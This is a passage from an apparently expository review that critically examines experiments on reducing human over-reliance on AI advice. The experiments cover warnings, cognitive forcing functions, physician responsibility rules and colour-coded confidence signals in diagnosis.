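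Participants in all three experiments could carry the AI's mistake into their later, unaided decisions. Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning reduced this effect, because only the unwarned group did reliably worse than people who had never had the AI. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and those groups did not differ reliably.

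Warned participants rejected hardly any more right advice than the others, but the task was too easy to establish that such a warning does no harm. People made few mistakes without an AI, so a participant who ignored every recommendation would have avoided the wrong advice and lost little by missing the right advice. In mammography or the diagnosis of rare diseases, the same suspicion could do much more harm. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

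The experiments also raise doubts about whether a lack of awareness is the problem. In the first, people given no information estimated afterwards that 22 percent of the AI's advice had been wrong, close to the true 17 percent, yet they followed its wrong advice more often than the other groups. In the third, more than 80 percent of both AI groups reported noticing errors. Some people may have noticed the errors late, or worked out the error rate only when asked. But people can also know that an AI makes mistakes and still not recognise a particular mistake when they see it.

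### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are steps in an interface that make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. One version showed the AI's suggestion only if the person asked for it. Another made people wait for it, and the third had them decide before seeing it and then let them change their answer.

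These steps reduced over-reliance more than displaying the AI's suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced it most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might remove the most protective version. The steps also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than they helped others, who may need the help most.

A method that reduces over-reliance should also let people benefit from the AI's right answers, which they may miss if they find the AI tiresome to consult. Later experiments in which people decided before seeing the AI's advice had mixed results. Deciding first protected the trainee teachers in Yan's study from misleading advice, but the radiologists in Fogliato's study kept many first answers that the AI could have corrected.

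It also matters which choice takes the extra effort. When Beck's participants had to type in a correction to reject a figure, they rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect. A step that makes rejecting advice harder than accepting it is likely to increase overreliance, the opposite of what Buçinca and colleagues intended.

### Telling physicians who is responsible

A deployer could also change who is held responsible for a mistake. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned licensed physicians to four groups and analysed results from 96 of them, 24 per group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own.

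Three groups of physicians read different statements about responsibility and saw reminders before giving their final answers. The "full" group read that the physician was responsible, and the "equal" group read that she shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. In the "dynamic" group, reminders of accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had no rule about responsibility.

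| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made no detectable difference, much as making Mosier's pilots accountable had no significant effect. Accuracy was lower with equal responsibility, though this could be due to chance. The gap between confidence and accuracy was also wider, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

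Physicians in the dynamic group agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did, so the dynamic rule did not work by making them reject more advice. The equal group also revised more often but had the lowest final accuracy. This suggests that the dynamic group was better at choosing when to change an answer, which is what a good remedy should achieve.

Liu and Wu did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI advice, so they cannot confirm this explanation. If GPT-5.2 was right about most of the cases, following it more often would have raised accuracy even if participants' judgement had not improved, though the equal group's poor result would then be hard to explain. It is also unclear whether the timing of the reminders mattered, as Liu and Wu propose, because the other two groups with a responsibility rule also saw reminders before their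 final answers.

The confidence results are less impressive than they look. Liu and Wu define the gap as the difference between a physician's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the physician was right. If they had measured it case by case, a gap of 0.04 would mean that physicians were almost certain when right and had almost no confidence when wrong. They more likely compared average confidence with average accuracy. If the gaps represent overconfidence, average confidence was about 74 percent in the control group and 76 percent in the dynamic group. The gap would then have shrunk because accuracy rose, and physicians might still not have known which of their answers were wrong.

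The procedure also did not address false confirmation. When a physician and the AI agreed, the system moved straight to the next case, so nothing prompted the physician to reconsider when both were wrong. The cases were simulated, so no physician faced real liability under any of the rules.

### Colour signals for doubtful advice

A planned trial in Pakistan would give physicians information about each recommendation instead of a general warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is due to include 50 physicians trained to use chatbots, but its registry entry lists it as not yet enrolling and has no results. All 50 will see ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in the recommendations for three.

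Half of the physicians will also see two "nudges", cues meant to influence behaviour without restricting choice. One is ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other is a coloured signal based on three language models' average confidence in the recommendation. Red means the average is lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is higher but below 100 percent, and green means all three models are 100 percent confident.

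A signal that varies from case to case, unlike a general warning, could help physicians reject wrong advice while still accepting correct advice. But in Rastogi's second experiment, people who knew when the AI was unsure were no more accurate overall than people without an AI.

The signal can help only if the models detect the errors. They may easily detect an error that researchers have added to a sound recommendation but miss one that a language model made, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. A green signal would then seem to confirm a wrong diagnosis. The colours could also discourage people from following good advice. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90 percent, a recommendation with an average confidence of 88 percent would get a red signal, even though it would probably be right if that confidence were justified.

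The trial's main result will be a score for the quality of physicians' reasoning. To show whether the colours improve judgement or only increase suspicion, the researchers would need to report that score separately for the three cases with planted errors and the three without.
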